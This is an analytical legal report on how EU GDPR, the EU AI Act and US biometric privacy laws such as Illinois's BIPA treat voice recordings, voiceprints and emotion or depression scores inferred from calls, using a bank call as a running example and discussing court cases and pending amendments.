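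The remaining traits on the list include racial or ethnic origin, political opinions, religious beliefs, trade union membership and sexual orientation. Accent is the most obvious vocal clue to these traits, though it is a poor guide to ethnicity.

The GDPR's list of sensitive data does not include emotion, age, gender or income. A company can therefore treat an agitation score as ordinary personal data unless the score reveals something listed, such as a mental illness. Ordinary data still have some protection. When Hungary's regulator fined Budapest Bank over its emotion software, it relied on rules that apply to all personal data, including those on legal basis, informing callers and their right to object.

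### What the Court of Justice has decided

Three judgments of the EU's Court of Justice deal with data that reveal a listed trait only indirectly.

In *OT* (C-184/20, 2022), Lithuanian law required the heads of publicly funded bodies to declare their private interests, and an ethics commission published much of each declaration online. OT, who ran an environmental organisation, had not filed a declaration and challenged the commission's finding that this broke the law. The declaration would have named OT's spouse or partner. Readers can often deduce someone's sexual orientation from their partner's name, even though the name isn't sensitive in itself.

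The Court held that data count as sensitive if someone could learn a person's sexual orientation from them by comparison or deduction. Article 9 speaks of data "revealing" ethnic origin or political opinions but of data "concerning" health or sexual orientation, which might suggest that the second group needs a closer link between the data and the sensitive information. The Court rejected this reading because it would make the level of protection depend on the type of sensitive information, and because Article 9 is meant to protect people from processing that could seriously interfere with their fundamental rights.

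*Meta Platforms* (C-252/21, 2023) arose after the German competition authority ordered Facebook to stop combining users' accounts with data about their activity on other websites and apps without their consent. Some of those sites, such as gay dating sites, relate to a trait listed in Article 9. The Court held that collecting data about visits to such sites and linking it to an account falls under Article 9 if the data can reveal such a trait of the user or anyone else.

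In the Meta case, the Court held that the prohibition applies whether or not the information is correct and whether or not the company was trying to obtain it, reasoning that the risk to people is the same either way. It added that if a company collects sensitive and ordinary data together and can't separate them at the time of collection, the prohibition covers the whole set. This could matter a lot for phone calls, because recording a caller's words also records their voice.

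In *Lindenapotheke* (C-21/23, 2024), a German pharmacist used Amazon to sell medicines that require no prescription but can only be sold by pharmacies. A competitor sued because customers had not explicitly consented to the processing of health data. Each order contained a name, a delivery address and a product.

The judges held that these were health data. An order connects a person with a medicine and therefore with what it treats, and the judges considered it enough that the medicine was for the customer with some degree of probability. If it was for a relative instead, the order might reveal something about the relative. The Court's adviser in the case, Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, had taken the opposite view. He reasoned that people also buy medicine for relatives or to keep in a cupboard, so an order supports only hypothetical conclusions about the buyer.

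These rulings are well suited to voice analysis, where many inferences are wrong. If a bank labels a healthy caller depressed, Article 9 applies even if the bank proves its software is unreliable or says it only wanted to forecast missed payments. Article 9 probably also protects callers labelled "not depressed", because that label is also a statement about their health.

### Does a recording count before anyone analyses it?

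The Court has not decided whether a recording is health data merely because software could detect an illness in it.

The judgments give some support for treating it as health data. They are based on what someone could learn from the data, and in *Lindenapotheke* nobody had to show that the pharmacist had worked out what was wrong with a customer. In a 2015 letter to the Commission about health apps, European regulators similarly counted raw sensor data as health data if someone could use them, alone or with other data, to draw a conclusion about a person's health. A year of pulse readings from a watch would fit that description better than the step count from a single walk.

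The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, took a narrower view of sensitive data in its 2020 guidelines on video devices. It wrote that footage of someone in a wheelchair is not special category data by itself, but becomes so when someone processes it to deduce a listed trait. A wheelchair is much easier to notice than depression in a voice, so if the footage isn't covered, an ordinary phone call shouldn't be either. But the Board adopted the guidelines before all three judgments, and its example is hard to reconcile with them.

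The deduction is also harder to make from a voice recording. Anyone can connect a partner's name with sexual orientation, or a medicine with the illness printed on its box, but connecting a voice with depression takes a trained model, and the result is still weak evidence. A court could reasonably hold that a recording nobody has analysed doesn't reveal an illness with enough probability.

That argument wouldn't cover every recording, because a listener can notice a severe stammer or badly slurred speech without software. It would also create a problem for companies, because an archive of old calls could become health data as models improve, even if the files never changed.

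Until the Court rules, a bank can be fairly sure that Article 9 applies once it runs a depression classifier, but it can't rule out that the article applies earlier.

### The UK regulator looks at intention

The United Kingdom kept the text of the GDPR when it left the EU, but its courts do not have to follow Court of Justice judgments given since the end of 2020, including these three. The Information Commissioner's Office, the UK regulator, uses a different test in its guidance on special category data. It looks at whether an organisation intends to infer a listed trait, or to treat someone differently because of such an inference.

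The regulator gives the example of surnames. Many surnames suggest an ethnic or religious background, but it would be impractical to treat every list of names as special category data. But Article 9 applies if a company sorts a list to find people of a particular background, perhaps to advertise to them.

Under this test, a bank's archive of calls would become health data once the bank used a model to look for depression in it, however inaccurate the model was, but not just because a model could find depression there. The two approaches therefore agree on deliberate inferences. They differ when a company holds revealing data but isn't looking for the trait, or says it isn't.

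The British test is easier for an honest company to follow because it knows its own intentions. But those intentions are harder for outsiders to check, and the company may change them after collecting the data. The test also does little to protect customers if someone steals the recordings, since a thief may well intend to draw the inferences that the bank avoided.

### Is almost everything sensitive?

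Critics object that the Court's reading leaves very little outside Article 9. A surname may indicate ethnicity, a regular lunch order may indicate religion, and a home address may indicate both. If a company must treat all of these as special category data, it needs explicit consent or another exception for routine tasks such as delivering a parcel. It would probably ask for consent more often or ignore the rule.

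The Centre for Information Policy Leadership's *Simplification that Delivers* (2026), a report from a think tank that works with companies on data policy, argues that too broad a definition of sensitive data doesn't protect people better, because it diverts companies' limited compliance staff from the risks that matter most. Solove goes further in *Data Is What Data Does* (2024). He thinks lawmakers should abandon lists of sensitive data and regulate according to harm and risk, since nearly all data can support a sensitive inference.

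The objection is strong against the broadest reading, under which any theoretical inference is enough, but weaker against the three judgments, where the link to a listed trait was fairly close. Those cases concerned a partner's name made public, a company that tracked people across websites, and orders for medicine. The Court could still set a minimum probability, or require that someone could draw the inference with ordinary means. It hasn't done either, so regulators have little guidance on which inferences are too remote to count.

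A narrower definition would also have a drawback, because a company might avoid Article 9 by inferring an illness instead of asking about it. Some scholars therefore propose regulating inferences separately, through a "right to reasonable inferences".

### Explicit consent and the purpose of a recording

Explicit consent requires a clear statement from the person, so staying on the line after an announcement isn't enough. The European Data Protection Board's guidelines on consent (2020) allow a company to obtain it by phone if the company explains the choice fairly and clearly, then asks for a specific confirmation, such as pressing a key or saying yes. A bank could do this in under a minute, but it would have to specifically mention the depression estimate.

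The caller must also be able to say no. In *Meta Platforms*, the Court held that users must be free to refuse individual uses of their data that the contract doesn't require, without losing the service. The company can offer an equivalent version without that processing, if necessary for an appropriate fee. A company's dominant position counts as evidence that people weren't free to refuse, but it doesn't automatically invalidate their consent.

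Article 5 sets a second limit by requiring companies to collect data for specified purposes and not to reuse them in incompatible ways. Under Article 6(4), a company that wants to reuse data without new consent must consider how closely the purposes are linked, the context in which it collected the data, how sensitive the data are, how the reuse could affect people, and what safeguards exist. A bank that records calls to settle disputes could probably replay one to check what a customer had agreed to, but nearly every factor would weigh against scoring the same call for depression.

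Purpose limitation applies to all personal data, so it protects callers even if the recording isn't special category data. But companies write their own purposes, and a phrase like "improving our services" could describe almost anything. Although the GDPR requires purposes to be specific, a customer is unlikely to find out how the bank interpreted such a phrase.

The Board's guidelines on virtual voice assistants (2021) separate four purposes for processing data: carrying out a request, improving the software, recognising the user, and building a profile for personalised content or advertising. Each purpose needs its own legal basis, so agreeing to have a question answered doesn't authorise building a profile.

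The guidelines call voice data "inherently biometric", which seems to conflict with the definition in Article 4(14). But they require an Article 9 exception only if the company uses the voice to identify someone or the data are sensitive for another reason. For identifying users by voice, they recommend keeping the voiceprint on the user's own device and offering another way to log in. They also advise designers to filter out background noise so that the device doesn't record other people or what is going on in the room.

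AI transcription raises the same problem in offices, and Spain's data protection authority has issued guidance on it. A tool that only turns speech into text doesn't need to identify anyone by voice, but many tools also label who is speaking. Separating "speaker 1" from "speaker 2" within one meeting probably isn't unique identification, because the labels mean nothing once the meeting ends. If the tool stores voiceprints to recognise the same people in later meetings, it identifies them, and each participant would have to give explicit consent. Using the recordings to train the supplier's model is a further purpose, which the company would have to justify separately.

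### The attempt to change Article 9

In November 2025 the European Commission, which drafts EU laws, proposed to amend the GDPR as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. A draft that leaked earlier that month would have limited most of Article 9 to data that "directly reveal" a listed trait. Under that wording, *OT* would probably have been decided differently, because sexual orientation can only be deduced from a partner's name. *Lindenapotheke* might have been decided differently too. A recording of a call would almost certainly have fallen outside Article 9. A depression score would have been less clear, because it is directly about health, but a company could argue that a guess derived from tone of voice reveals nothing directly.

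The Commission removed the change before it published the proposal. Anu Talus, chair of the European Data Protection Board, said she was "quite relieved" (Newman, 2025, *EDPB chair relieved changes to sensitive data scope dropped from GDPR amendments*).

The proposal instead added two exceptions to Article 9, one of them for biometric checks under the user's sole control. This exception seems meant for cases like a phone that stores its owner's voiceprint and checks it locally, while a bank that keeps millions of voiceprints on its own servers would have trouble qualifying. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard notes that EU data protection bodies wanted the preamble to say that companies should use less intrusive methods where reasonable.

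The other exception concerns sensitive data that remain in an AI system although the company wasn't trying to process them, according to a note from the Council of the EU, where the member states' governments negotiate. Governments disagreed about it, and in the Council's *Digital omnibus on GDPR/P2B*, a collection of their comments, Latvia objected that an exception for a single technology goes against the GDPR's principle of treating all technologies alike. By June 2026, Denmark was complaining in the Council's *Comments on the Presidency revised compromise text* (2026) that changes to the exception, and the removal of a separate article on AI and legitimate interest, left hardly any real simplification for AI. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) recommended adopting both provisions.

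The governments agreed on a common position on 21 October 2026, in document ST 14756/26, and brought back the article on legitimate interest under a new number. According to *Daten-Omnibus* (Cornelißen, 2026), the text allows special category data in training data only incidentally and as a residue, and a company may not collect them on purpose. A company that finds such data must delete them or, if deletion is technically impossible, keep them out of the system's outputs and away from third parties.

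These conditions suit text better than voice. A developer that trains a model on transcripts can delete a sentence in which a customer mentions depression, but the trace that depression leaves in a voice can't be removed without deleting the recording. A developer of voice models would therefore often have to rely on the fallback. Keeping health out of the outputs would stop a model from answering "this caller sounds depressed", but the experiments on audio language models showed that information about a speaker can remain inside a model even when its answers don't contain it. A developer that lets others download the model might also be passing that information to third parties.

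None of this would make the bank's depression score legal. The exception is for companies that come across sensitive data while doing something else, and the bank is estimating depression on purpose.

The article on legitimate interest is more contentious. It would let companies develop and operate AI on that basis without asking for consent. According to noyb, an Austrian privacy organisation, the text assumes that a company's interest outweighs people's rights. In *AI* (2026), noyb calls this "digital expropriation" and argues that the promised safeguards only repeat duties companies already have. Cornelißen, however, thinks a company would still have to weigh its interest against the interests of the people affected. Even if noyb is right, the article would supply only the legal basis that Article 6 requires, and a company processing special category data would still need an exception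 under Article 9.

The governments also want a new rule that pseudonymised data, from which someone has removed the names, would not count as personal for a recipient who can't identify the people. A company that processes data on someone else's behalf would remain bound by the GDPR, so a bank couldn't avoid the law by sending calls without names to a contractor for scoring. It is harder to determine whether the data would be personal for an independent recipient, which may be able to recognise the voices.

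Parliament has not yet settled its position. A draft report would strengthen privacy protections and undo some of the proposed relief for companies, according to MLex's *Stronger privacy safeguards proposed for EU Digital Omnibus*. The drafters presented the report on 13 July (Tar, 2026, *EU lawmakers' first draft sets stage for changes to Digital Omnibus package*).

The final text could look quite different, because members have since proposed more than 1,000 amendments. *Data Privacy Ranking*, from the campaign site GDPR-OMNIBUS, gives the European People's Party, the largest group, by far the worst privacy score, and the Greens the best. The scores depend on the campaign's own view of what weakens privacy, so they are better evidence that the groups disagree than of how much they disagree.

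Parliament is expected to decide in February 2027 (Rudl, 2026, *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*), and the final negotiations can start only after that (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*). In the meantime, Article 9 applies as it stands, under the Court's broad reading.

### The bank call under Article 9

The table applies the two tests to what the bank might hold after a call in which the customer doesn't mention their health.

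| What the bank holds | Special category data in the EU? | Under the UK regulator's test? |
|---|---|---|
| Recording of the call | Unsettled | Not unless the bank uses it to infer a listed trait |
| Voiceprint used to recognise the caller | Yes | Yes |
| Agitation score | Only if it reveals something listed, such as an illness | Only if the bank uses it to infer such a trait |
| Depression estimate | Yes, even if it is wrong | Yes, even if it is wrong |

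The UK's Information Commissioner's Office has already dealt with a case very close to the first inference, recognising the caller. HMRC, the UK tax authority, had enrolled about seven million helpline callers in a system that used their voices as passwords. In 2019, when the UK was still in the EU, the regulator found that HMRC had not given callers enough information or a proper chance to refuse. It ordered HMRC to delete the voiceprints of everyone who had not explicitly consented, about five million people.

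Consent from enrolled customers would not be enough if the bank wanted to identify callers who give no name. The software would have to turn each unknown voice into a voiceprint before it could search for a match. Some callers would never have enrolled, so the bank would be processing their biometric data without their consent.

The bank has the most freedom with the agitation score. It could try to rely on legitimate interest, but it would have to tell callers about the score and let them object, and Budapest Bank's fine shows that a regulator may reject the argument. A series of scores is riskier than one, because an employee who sees in the bank's file that a customer has sounded distressed on every call for six months might reasonably suspect a mental illness. Under *Meta Platforms*, saying that it only wanted to measure the quality of its service wouldn't help the bank.

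For the depression estimate, the bank needs explicit consent or a specific law that permits the processing. One UK law allows organisations to use health data to protect the finances of adults whose illness or disability makes it harder for them to protect themselves. It applies only if the person can't consent, the organisation can't reasonably be expected to obtain consent, or asking would undermine the protection. A bank could say that it scores callers for this reason, but it already has the customer on the phone, so in most cases it could ask for consent.

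## What does the EU AI Act forbid, and what does it only regulate?

Under the GDPR, a bank may estimate whether a caller is depressed if the caller explicitly consents. The European Parliament and Council's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), or AI Act, bans some inferences even if the person consents, and sets conditions for others. The GDPR still applies alongside the AI Act.

### What counts as biometric

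The AI Act's definition of biometric data, which appears in Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy*, is close to the GDPR's but doesn't require the data to allow or confirm a person's unique identification. If a bank computes an embedding of a caller's voice only to score agitation, that embedding is therefore biometric data under the AI Act, even if it could not be used to recognise the caller.

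The *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (European Commission, 2025) list voice, gait, typing, eye movements and heartbeats as sources of biometric data, so the definition covers data from headsets and fitness watches as well as phone calls. The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

The Act defines an emotion recognition system as one meant to identify or infer people's emotions or intentions from their biometric data. A biometric categorisation system is one meant to use such data to assign people to categories, such as age groups. The second definition excludes a feature that is ancillary to another commercial service and strictly necessary for technical reasons. The Commission's example is a shopping filter that analyses a customer's face so they can preview a product on themselves. A social network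 that sorts users by political views to target advertising can't use this exclusion, because the sorting isn't technically necessary.

Both definitions depend on purpose, so it is less clear how they apply to a general-purpose audio model, whose developer might not sell it for either task. But the bans also cover use, so an employer who asks such a model whether an employee sounds angry could break the law even if the developer did not.

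### Emotions at work and in education

Article 5 bans AI systems that infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. The Commission's 2021 proposal had no such ban, and Global Workplace Law & Policy's *The prohibition of AI emotion recognition technologies in the workplace* (2025) welcomes its addition. The Act's preamble justifies the ban by the technology's weak scientific basis and the imbalance of power between employers and workers, and between schools and students.

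The European Commission interprets "workplace" broadly. The term covers contractors, volunteers and job applicants, so a company may not score candidates' emotions from their tone of voice. It also covers video meetings, so software may not track a team's emotional tone during them.

The ban does not mention biometric data, but the Commission interprets it as covering only inferences from biometric data, to match the definition of emotion recognition. On this reading, software may infer an employee's mood from what they write but not from how they type. A call centre could probably transcribe its employees' calls and score the words for emotion, and words can reveal a lot about how someone feels. The Court could still decide that the ban covers text.

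Physical states such as pain and fatigue are not emotions under the Act, so an employer may use a camera to detect that a driver is falling asleep. Software may also register a smile or a raised voice, as long as nobody uses these signs to infer an emotion. A call centre could measure how loudly its staff speak, but it could not label the loud ones angry. Nor could it say they have an "angry attitude", because the Commission treats attitudes as emotions for this purpose.

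Depression is harder to classify because the Commission writes that identifying whether a person is sick is not emotion recognition, but also that a system for detecting burnout or depression at work would remain prohibited. An employer's argument that depression is an illness and therefore outside the ban looks weak, because the Commission specifically mentions depression and the preamble excludes only physical states.

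The Commission interprets the exceptions narrowly. "Medical reasons" covers treatment with certified medical devices, but not general monitoring of stress or wellbeing. "Safety" means protecting life and health, so preventing theft or fraud doesn't count. An employer could measure the anxiety of someone who works with dangerous chemicals, but could not use the data to judge their performance. The Commission also allows a call centre to use emotion recognition for an employee's personal training if the results never reach the personnel department and have no effect on the employee's job.

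A university may track students' eyes during an online exam to see whether they are looking at forbidden notes, but it may not use the same recording to infer that they are anxious.

### The categories on the list

Article 5 also bans biometric categorisation systems that sort individuals by inferred race, religious or philosophical beliefs, political opinions, trade union membership, sexual orientation or sex life. This ban applies everywhere, including in shops, banks and games. One of the European Commission's examples is a system that "claims to be capable" of deducing race from a voice, which suggests that a seller can't escape the ban by showing that the product doesn't work.

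Health is not on the list, although it is among the special categories in Article 9 of the GDPR. Outside work and education, the Act therefore does not ban software that infers depression or Parkinson's disease from a voice. Doctors may want to use such software, which is a good reason not to ban all of it, but legislators could have banned it with a medical exception, as they did for inferring emotions at work.

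The AI Act classifies inferring someone's health from biometric data as "high-risk", which means it is legal under the Act if the system meets certain requirements. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) give the example of software that analyses how patients walk and sorts them into early and advanced stages of a disease.

The draft also treats inferring ethnic origin as high-risk rather than banned, because the list in Article 5 mentions race but not ethnic origin. This distinction will be difficult to apply. If a company trained a model to sort callers by accent, using it to infer race would be illegal, while using it to infer ethnic origin would be high-risk, even though the software and the scores might be identical.

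Sorting people by age or gender is not banned or high-risk under these rules, because the GDPR does not treat either trait as a special category. Developers may also label the recordings in a collection by race or another listed trait, for example to check that the collection represents different groups fairly.

### What high-risk means

The Act treats all emotion recognition that it does not ban as high-risk. The provider, usually the company that develops the system, must manage its risks, examine the training data for bias, document how the system works, enable human oversight and achieve an appropriate level of accuracy. The deployer, the organisation that uses the system, must follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee it and keep its logs. A bank that adapts a general-purpose model to score its customers' emotions can become a provider and take on the provider's duties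 too.

Under the European Commission's draft, software that judges call-centre customers' satisfaction from their tone, pitch and volume is high-risk, even if the company only wants statistics. A game that tracks players' faces and gaze to measure their excitement is also high-risk, as is a smartwatch that infers its wearer's mood from their heart rate, even if nobody else sees the result.

The smartwatch example will probably be discussed in the wearables industry, according to heise online's *Brussels Orders Algorithms*. Manufacturers could reasonably argue that someone who buys a watch to track their own mood needs less protection than a caller whose bank scores them. But the wearer may still act on a wrong reading, and the manufacturer may hold the data.

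A company can sometimes avoid the high-risk category by showing that its system performs only a minor task, such as sorting documents. This exemption does not cover profiling, which means automatically evaluating aspects of a person such as their health or behaviour. A bank that stores an agitation or depression score for each customer is profiling them, so it could not claim the exemption by arguing that the score only helps staff prepare a decision.

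The draft guidelines may change. The Commission promised to adopt the final version by the end of 2026, according to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* (2026).

### Which rules apply in December 2026

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (July 2026) amended the Act to postpone the high-risk rules, but it did not postpone the two bans or the duty to tell people about these systems.

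| Rule | Original start | Start after the amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Bans on emotion inference and on sorting by listed traits | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged |
| Duty to tell people about emotion recognition and biometric categorisation | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| High-risk duties for these systems | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk duties for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

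A system already on the market when the high-risk duties begin is exempt from them unless its design changes significantly. The exemption covers the type and model, so a company that launches an emotion scorer in November 2027 could keep selling identical copies without meeting the requirements. This rewards companies for launching early and for leaving a flawed design alone. Most software changes often, so many exemptions may not last long, but that depends on which changes regulators consider significant. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

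The exemption is also loosely worded. It excuses operators of older high-risk systems from "this Regulation", apart from the bans, so a company might argue that it doesn't have to tell people it is using such a system either. The preamble supports a narrower reading, since it discusses the exemption only in connection with the high-risk rules.

National market surveillance authorities enforce most of these provisions. A company that breaks a ban can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For breaches of the disclosure and high-risk duties, the maximum is €15 million or 3%. The fines depend on authorities being ready to investigate. The amending law's preamble lists the late creation of national authorities as one reason for the delay.

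### What a company has to tell people

Article 50 requires deployers of emotion recognition or biometric categorisation systems to inform everyone exposed to them that the system is operating. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) state that the duty covers later analysis of a recording as well as live analysis. It also covers sorting people by age or gender, even though such sorting isn't high-risk.

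The notice can be short, such as a message before a game starts or an announcement played by a bank. The company must give it by the time the person is first exposed to the system, but the AI Act doesn't require the company to explain why it is using the system. A bank might therefore satisfy Article 50 by announcing that it uses "biometric categorisation", without mentioning depression. The GDPR would still require the bank to state its purpose.

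A bank that runs an emotion model on last year's calls would probably have to contact the callers before starting the analysis, because an announcement on today's calls won't reach them. The duty to inform also extends to a caller's partner who speaks in the background, whom the bank may not be able to contact.

Article 50 gives people information but no right to refuse. The European Commission stresses that informing people does not make a system lawful. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* points out that a system outside the bans may still be illegal under the GDPR. A customer who hears the notice and wants to object may have to rely on the GDPR.

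### Are the limits in the right place?

The AI Act's bans protect employees who can't freely refuse emotion tracking, because the bans apply even when an employee has signed a form agreeing to it. They restrict the inference but not the recording, so a call centre can still keep its calls for settling disputes. A drawback is that some employees might have welcomed an early warning of burnout, though they can still seek a test outside work.

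The same reasoning would justify more protection for some customers. Someone who owes a bank money also has little power, and may find it as hard to refuse as an employee does. The Act protects this customer only partly, by banning AI that exploits someone's age, disability or economic situation to distort their behaviour in a way that causes, or is likely to cause, significant harm. The ban might stop a bank from using a depression score to push a struggling customer into an expensive loan, but it would be much harder to apply if the bank refused them an overdraft.

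Digital rights groups, including Access Now and European Digital Rights, wanted a complete ban on emotion recognition and criticised the Act for letting police and border authorities use it. The European Commission's draft confirms that police body cameras used to look for signs of anger are high-risk, not banned. Article 50 also lets authorities use such systems without telling people, if the law permits this for fighting crime and there are safeguards. The groups' objection is persuasive, because wrongly judging someone to be angry can do more harm in a police encounter than in a call centre.

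The case for lighter rules is mostly practical. According to the European Parliament and Council, late technical standards made compliance a heavier burden than expected. This is a fair reason to give companies more time, since they can hardly prove that they meet a standard that doesn't exist yet, but a weaker reason to exempt products they launch before the new deadline.

### Both ends of the bank call

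The table shows how the Act treats what software might infer about the two people on the line.

| Inference | About the customer | About the bank's employee |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a voice matches a claimed identity | Not high-risk | Not high-risk |
| Agitation, from the voice | Legal with notice; high-risk duties from December 2027 | Banned, except for medical or safety reasons |
| Depression, from the voice | Legal with notice; high-risk duties from December 2027 | Banned, in the Commission's view |
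| Race or sexual orientation, from the voice | Banned | Banned |
| Mood, from a transcript | Outside the emotion rules | Outside the ban, in the Commission's view |

"Legal" here refers only to the AI Act, and the depression estimate would still have to satisfy Article 9 of the GDPR.

The European Commission says that a call centre may track customers' anger or impatience, for example to help employees cope with them. But the call also carries the employee's voice, and Conventus Law's *New EU AI Act Guidelines* adds the condition that the company must not track employees' emotions at the same time. The Commission attaches this condition to cameras used to detect suspicious customers in a supermarket or bank, but not to its call-centre example. It is safest to record the two voices on separate channels and analyse only the customer's, because software that separates voices after the call makes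 mistakes, and each mistake could produce a score for the employee.

The bank could also score only its customers' emotions and give employees poor ratings when their callers sound angry. The emotion ban probably doesn't cover this, because the software doesn't infer the employees' feelings. The Act classifies systems that evaluate workers' performance as high-risk, but the duties for high-risk systems also start only in December 2027. The Act allows member states to pass stricter laws to protect workers without waiting until then.

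## What do American biometric and health-data laws cover?

The United States has no general privacy statute like the GDPR. Legal protection for a caller's voice depends on the state the caller lives in, the kind of company that answers the phone, and what the company extracts from the call. The law companies fear most is Illinois's *Biometric Information Privacy Act* (2008), or BIPA.

### What BIPA requires

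BIPA protects "biometric identifiers" and "biometric information". Biometric identifiers are fingerprints, voiceprints, and scans of the retina, iris, or hand or face geometry. Photographs, demographic data and descriptions such as height do not count. Biometric information is any information "based on an individual's biometric identifier used to identify an individual".

In Illinois, before a private company collects biometric identifiers or biometric information, it must tell the person in writing that it is doing so, for what specific purpose and for how long. It must also obtain a written release, which means informed written consent or an electronic signature. Illinois lets employers make the release a condition of employment, whereas European regulators doubt that workers can refuse freely. The company must publish a schedule for destroying the data and destroy them once the purpose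 is met or within three years of the person's last contact, whichever comes first.

BIPA also forbids companies to "sell, lease, trade, or otherwise profit from" the data. Courts read this ban narrowly. Judge Susan Illston of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California explained in *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024) that a company breaks the ban by giving others access to biometric data, directly or inside a product, in return for something of value. Using the data to improve its own technology isn't enough. A retailer that ran a mood classifier on voiceprints it had collected and sold more as a result would probably not break the ban.

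Individuals can sue under BIPA and claim $1,000 for a negligent violation or $5,000 for an intentional or reckless one, or their actual losses if those are higher, plus legal fees. In a 2019 case against the theme-park company Six Flags, the Illinois Supreme Court ruled that they don't have to show any harm beyond the violation. According to Duane Morris' *The Class Action Weekly Wire* (2025), a federal judge allowed 1.2 million users of Amazon's Alexa to sue as a class over voice data. If each proved one negligent violation, Amazon would owe $1.2 billion.

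Potential damages used to be larger. In 2023 the same court held, in a case against the restaurant chain White Castle, that every scan of an employee's finger was a separate violation. In August 2024 the legislature amended the law so that a company that repeatedly collects the same identifier from the same person by the same method commits only one violation, for which the person can recover damages at most once. A customer whose voice a company captured on three calls could once have claimed $3,000 for negligence and can now claim $1,000. The same limit applies to repeated disclosure to the same recipient. The published text of the law shows no later changes.

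### Data that could identify someone

BIPA does not define "voiceprint", so courts have had to decide how a voiceprint differs from a recording. The main case began in 2023, when Natalie Delgado, a Facebook user in Illinois, sued Meta. She alleged that Meta had made a voiceprint when she dictated messages, sent audio clips and made calls through its Messenger app. Meta replied that it had only recordings and that she did not claim it had used them to identify her.

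In the 2024 order, Judge Illston held that the data need only be capable of identifying someone. She let the main claims proceed, partly because of a Meta patent on recognising users by voice. In one of the patent's examples, a device in Marsha's house picks up the voice of a visitor called Jan, recognises her from her voice and her online connection to Marsha, and chooses advertisements for them both. A company can patent a method without using it, and she did not decide whether Meta does this.

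An appeals court then clarified the test in *Zellmer v. Meta*. Facebook had turned faces in uploaded photos into "face signatures", including the face of a man who had no account. BIPA did not apply to these signatures because the evidence showed that they could not identify anyone. But the appeals court endorsed the view that BIPA does apply to face scans that could identify someone, even if the company never uses them that way. Judge Illston's *Order Re: Discovery Dispute* (January 2025) summarises this ruling and, on that basis, requires Meta to disclose what its voice technology was able to do, not just what it had set up for users in Illinois.

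In June 2026 the judge denied Meta summary judgment, which would have ended the case without a trial, because the parties still disputed whether Meta had obtained Delgado's recordings in a way capable of identifying her (Law360's *Meta Fails To Knock Out BIPA Voiceprint Privacy Claims*). A month later Meta failed to get permission for an immediate appeal because *Zellmer* had already set the legal test (MLex's *Meta fails to get quick appeal in US case over voiceprints* (2026)). No court has yet found that Meta made a voiceprint.

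According to *The Voiceprint You Didn't Mean to Create*, by the law firm Barnes & Thornburg, the judge was persuaded by evidence that Meta can link recordings to accounts and has systems for probabilistic matching. The judge rejected Meta's argument that a voiceprint requires formal enrolment, but declined to say exactly when a recording becomes a voiceprint.

A link to a customer's account is doubtful evidence that a recording contains a voiceprint. The name on the account identifies the customer, even if the sound is too poor to recognise anybody. If such a link were enough, almost every recorded customer call in Illinois would contain a voiceprint. Software that can match a voice to a person without the account would be much better evidence.

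### What this means for a mood or health score

BIPA probably doesn't cover an agitation or depression score, because thousands of people share the same score and it can't identify any of them. But BIPA may cover the embedding used to compute the score if software could also use it to tell speakers apart. A company that computed such embeddings to score callers' moods might need a written release, even if it never tried to recognise a caller, and it would have to state the purpose. By contrast, Article 9 of the GDPR probably wouldn't treat the same embedding as sensitive.

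BIPA would probably not apply to a company that scored only the loudness and speed of a caller's speech, even though the company would be drawing the same conclusion about the caller. The law's protection depends on how engineers build the software, and hardly at all on how private the conclusion is.

Plaintiffs could also argue that BIPA covers a depression score computed from a login voiceprint, because the score is information based on an identifier "used to identify an individual." This works only if the quoted words, from the definition of biometric information, describe the identifier. BIPA doesn't cover the score if they describe the information instead, and that reading fits *Zellmer* better.

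A signal that can identify people is covered only if it is also on the list. The list does not include movement data from headsets or heartbeats. An eye tracker may capture an iris scan, which is listed, but the path of a person's gaze is not an iris scan.

### When terms of service count as permission

Meta won a similar case in California. Nicholas Robinson, a California resident, claimed that Meta had broken an anti-hacking law by collecting his voiceprint during a Messenger call. On 15 September 2026, Judge Charles Breyer ruled that Robinson had consented by accepting Meta's terms of service, according to MediaPost's *Meta Defeats Privacy Suit Over 'Voiceprints'* (2026). Law360's *Meta Beats Proposed Privacy Class Action Over 'Voiceprints'* adds that Robinson had agreed to Meta's use of his personal data when he signed up.

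Anti-hacking laws punish people who access computers or take data without permission. Robinson's claim failed because the judge found that he had given permission, so it didn't matter whether Meta had made a voiceprint. This reasoning suits a law aimed at intruders, though few users who accept terms that give this permission will have thought about their voices.

BIPA requires more specific permission. A general agreement to the use of personal data doesn't disclose that a company is making a voiceprint, why it is doing so, or how long it will keep the voiceprint. The California ruling therefore gives Meta little help in Illinois, where the Delgado case continues, as Kimery (2026) notes in *Meta defeats California voiceprint suit as judge finds data use authorized*.

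Meta had also tried to avoid BIPA altogether by citing its terms, which say that California law governs disputes. Judge Illston rejected that argument in 2024. California's privacy act protects only Californians and lets individuals sue only after a security breach, so a user in Illinois would have lost both the protection and the right to enforce it. A federal court in Illinois reached the same result in *Hartman v. Meta*, according to DLA Piper's *Illinois law trumps Meta's California choice-of-law provision in BIPA class action* (2026).

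### Walmart's calls and Otter's meetings

In August 2026, two Illinois customers made claims against Walmart that describe a situation much like the bank call. They allege that when people phone a store, an AI system measures their pitch, cadence, tone and sound frequencies and turns them into a template that could identify them later. They also allege "emotional tracking", saying the system uses volume and speech patterns to judge how frustrated or urgent a caller sounds (TechRepublic's *Walmart Accused of Creating Voiceprints From Customer Service Calls* (2026)).

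Walmart tells callers that it may record the call and their voice "for business purposes, including fraud prevention". The plaintiffs object that this doesn't explain the other purposes or who receives the data (Robert, 2026, *Walmart faces lawsuit over alleged collection of customers' voice prints*). The announcement is also spoken rather than written, and callers don't give a written release by staying on the line.

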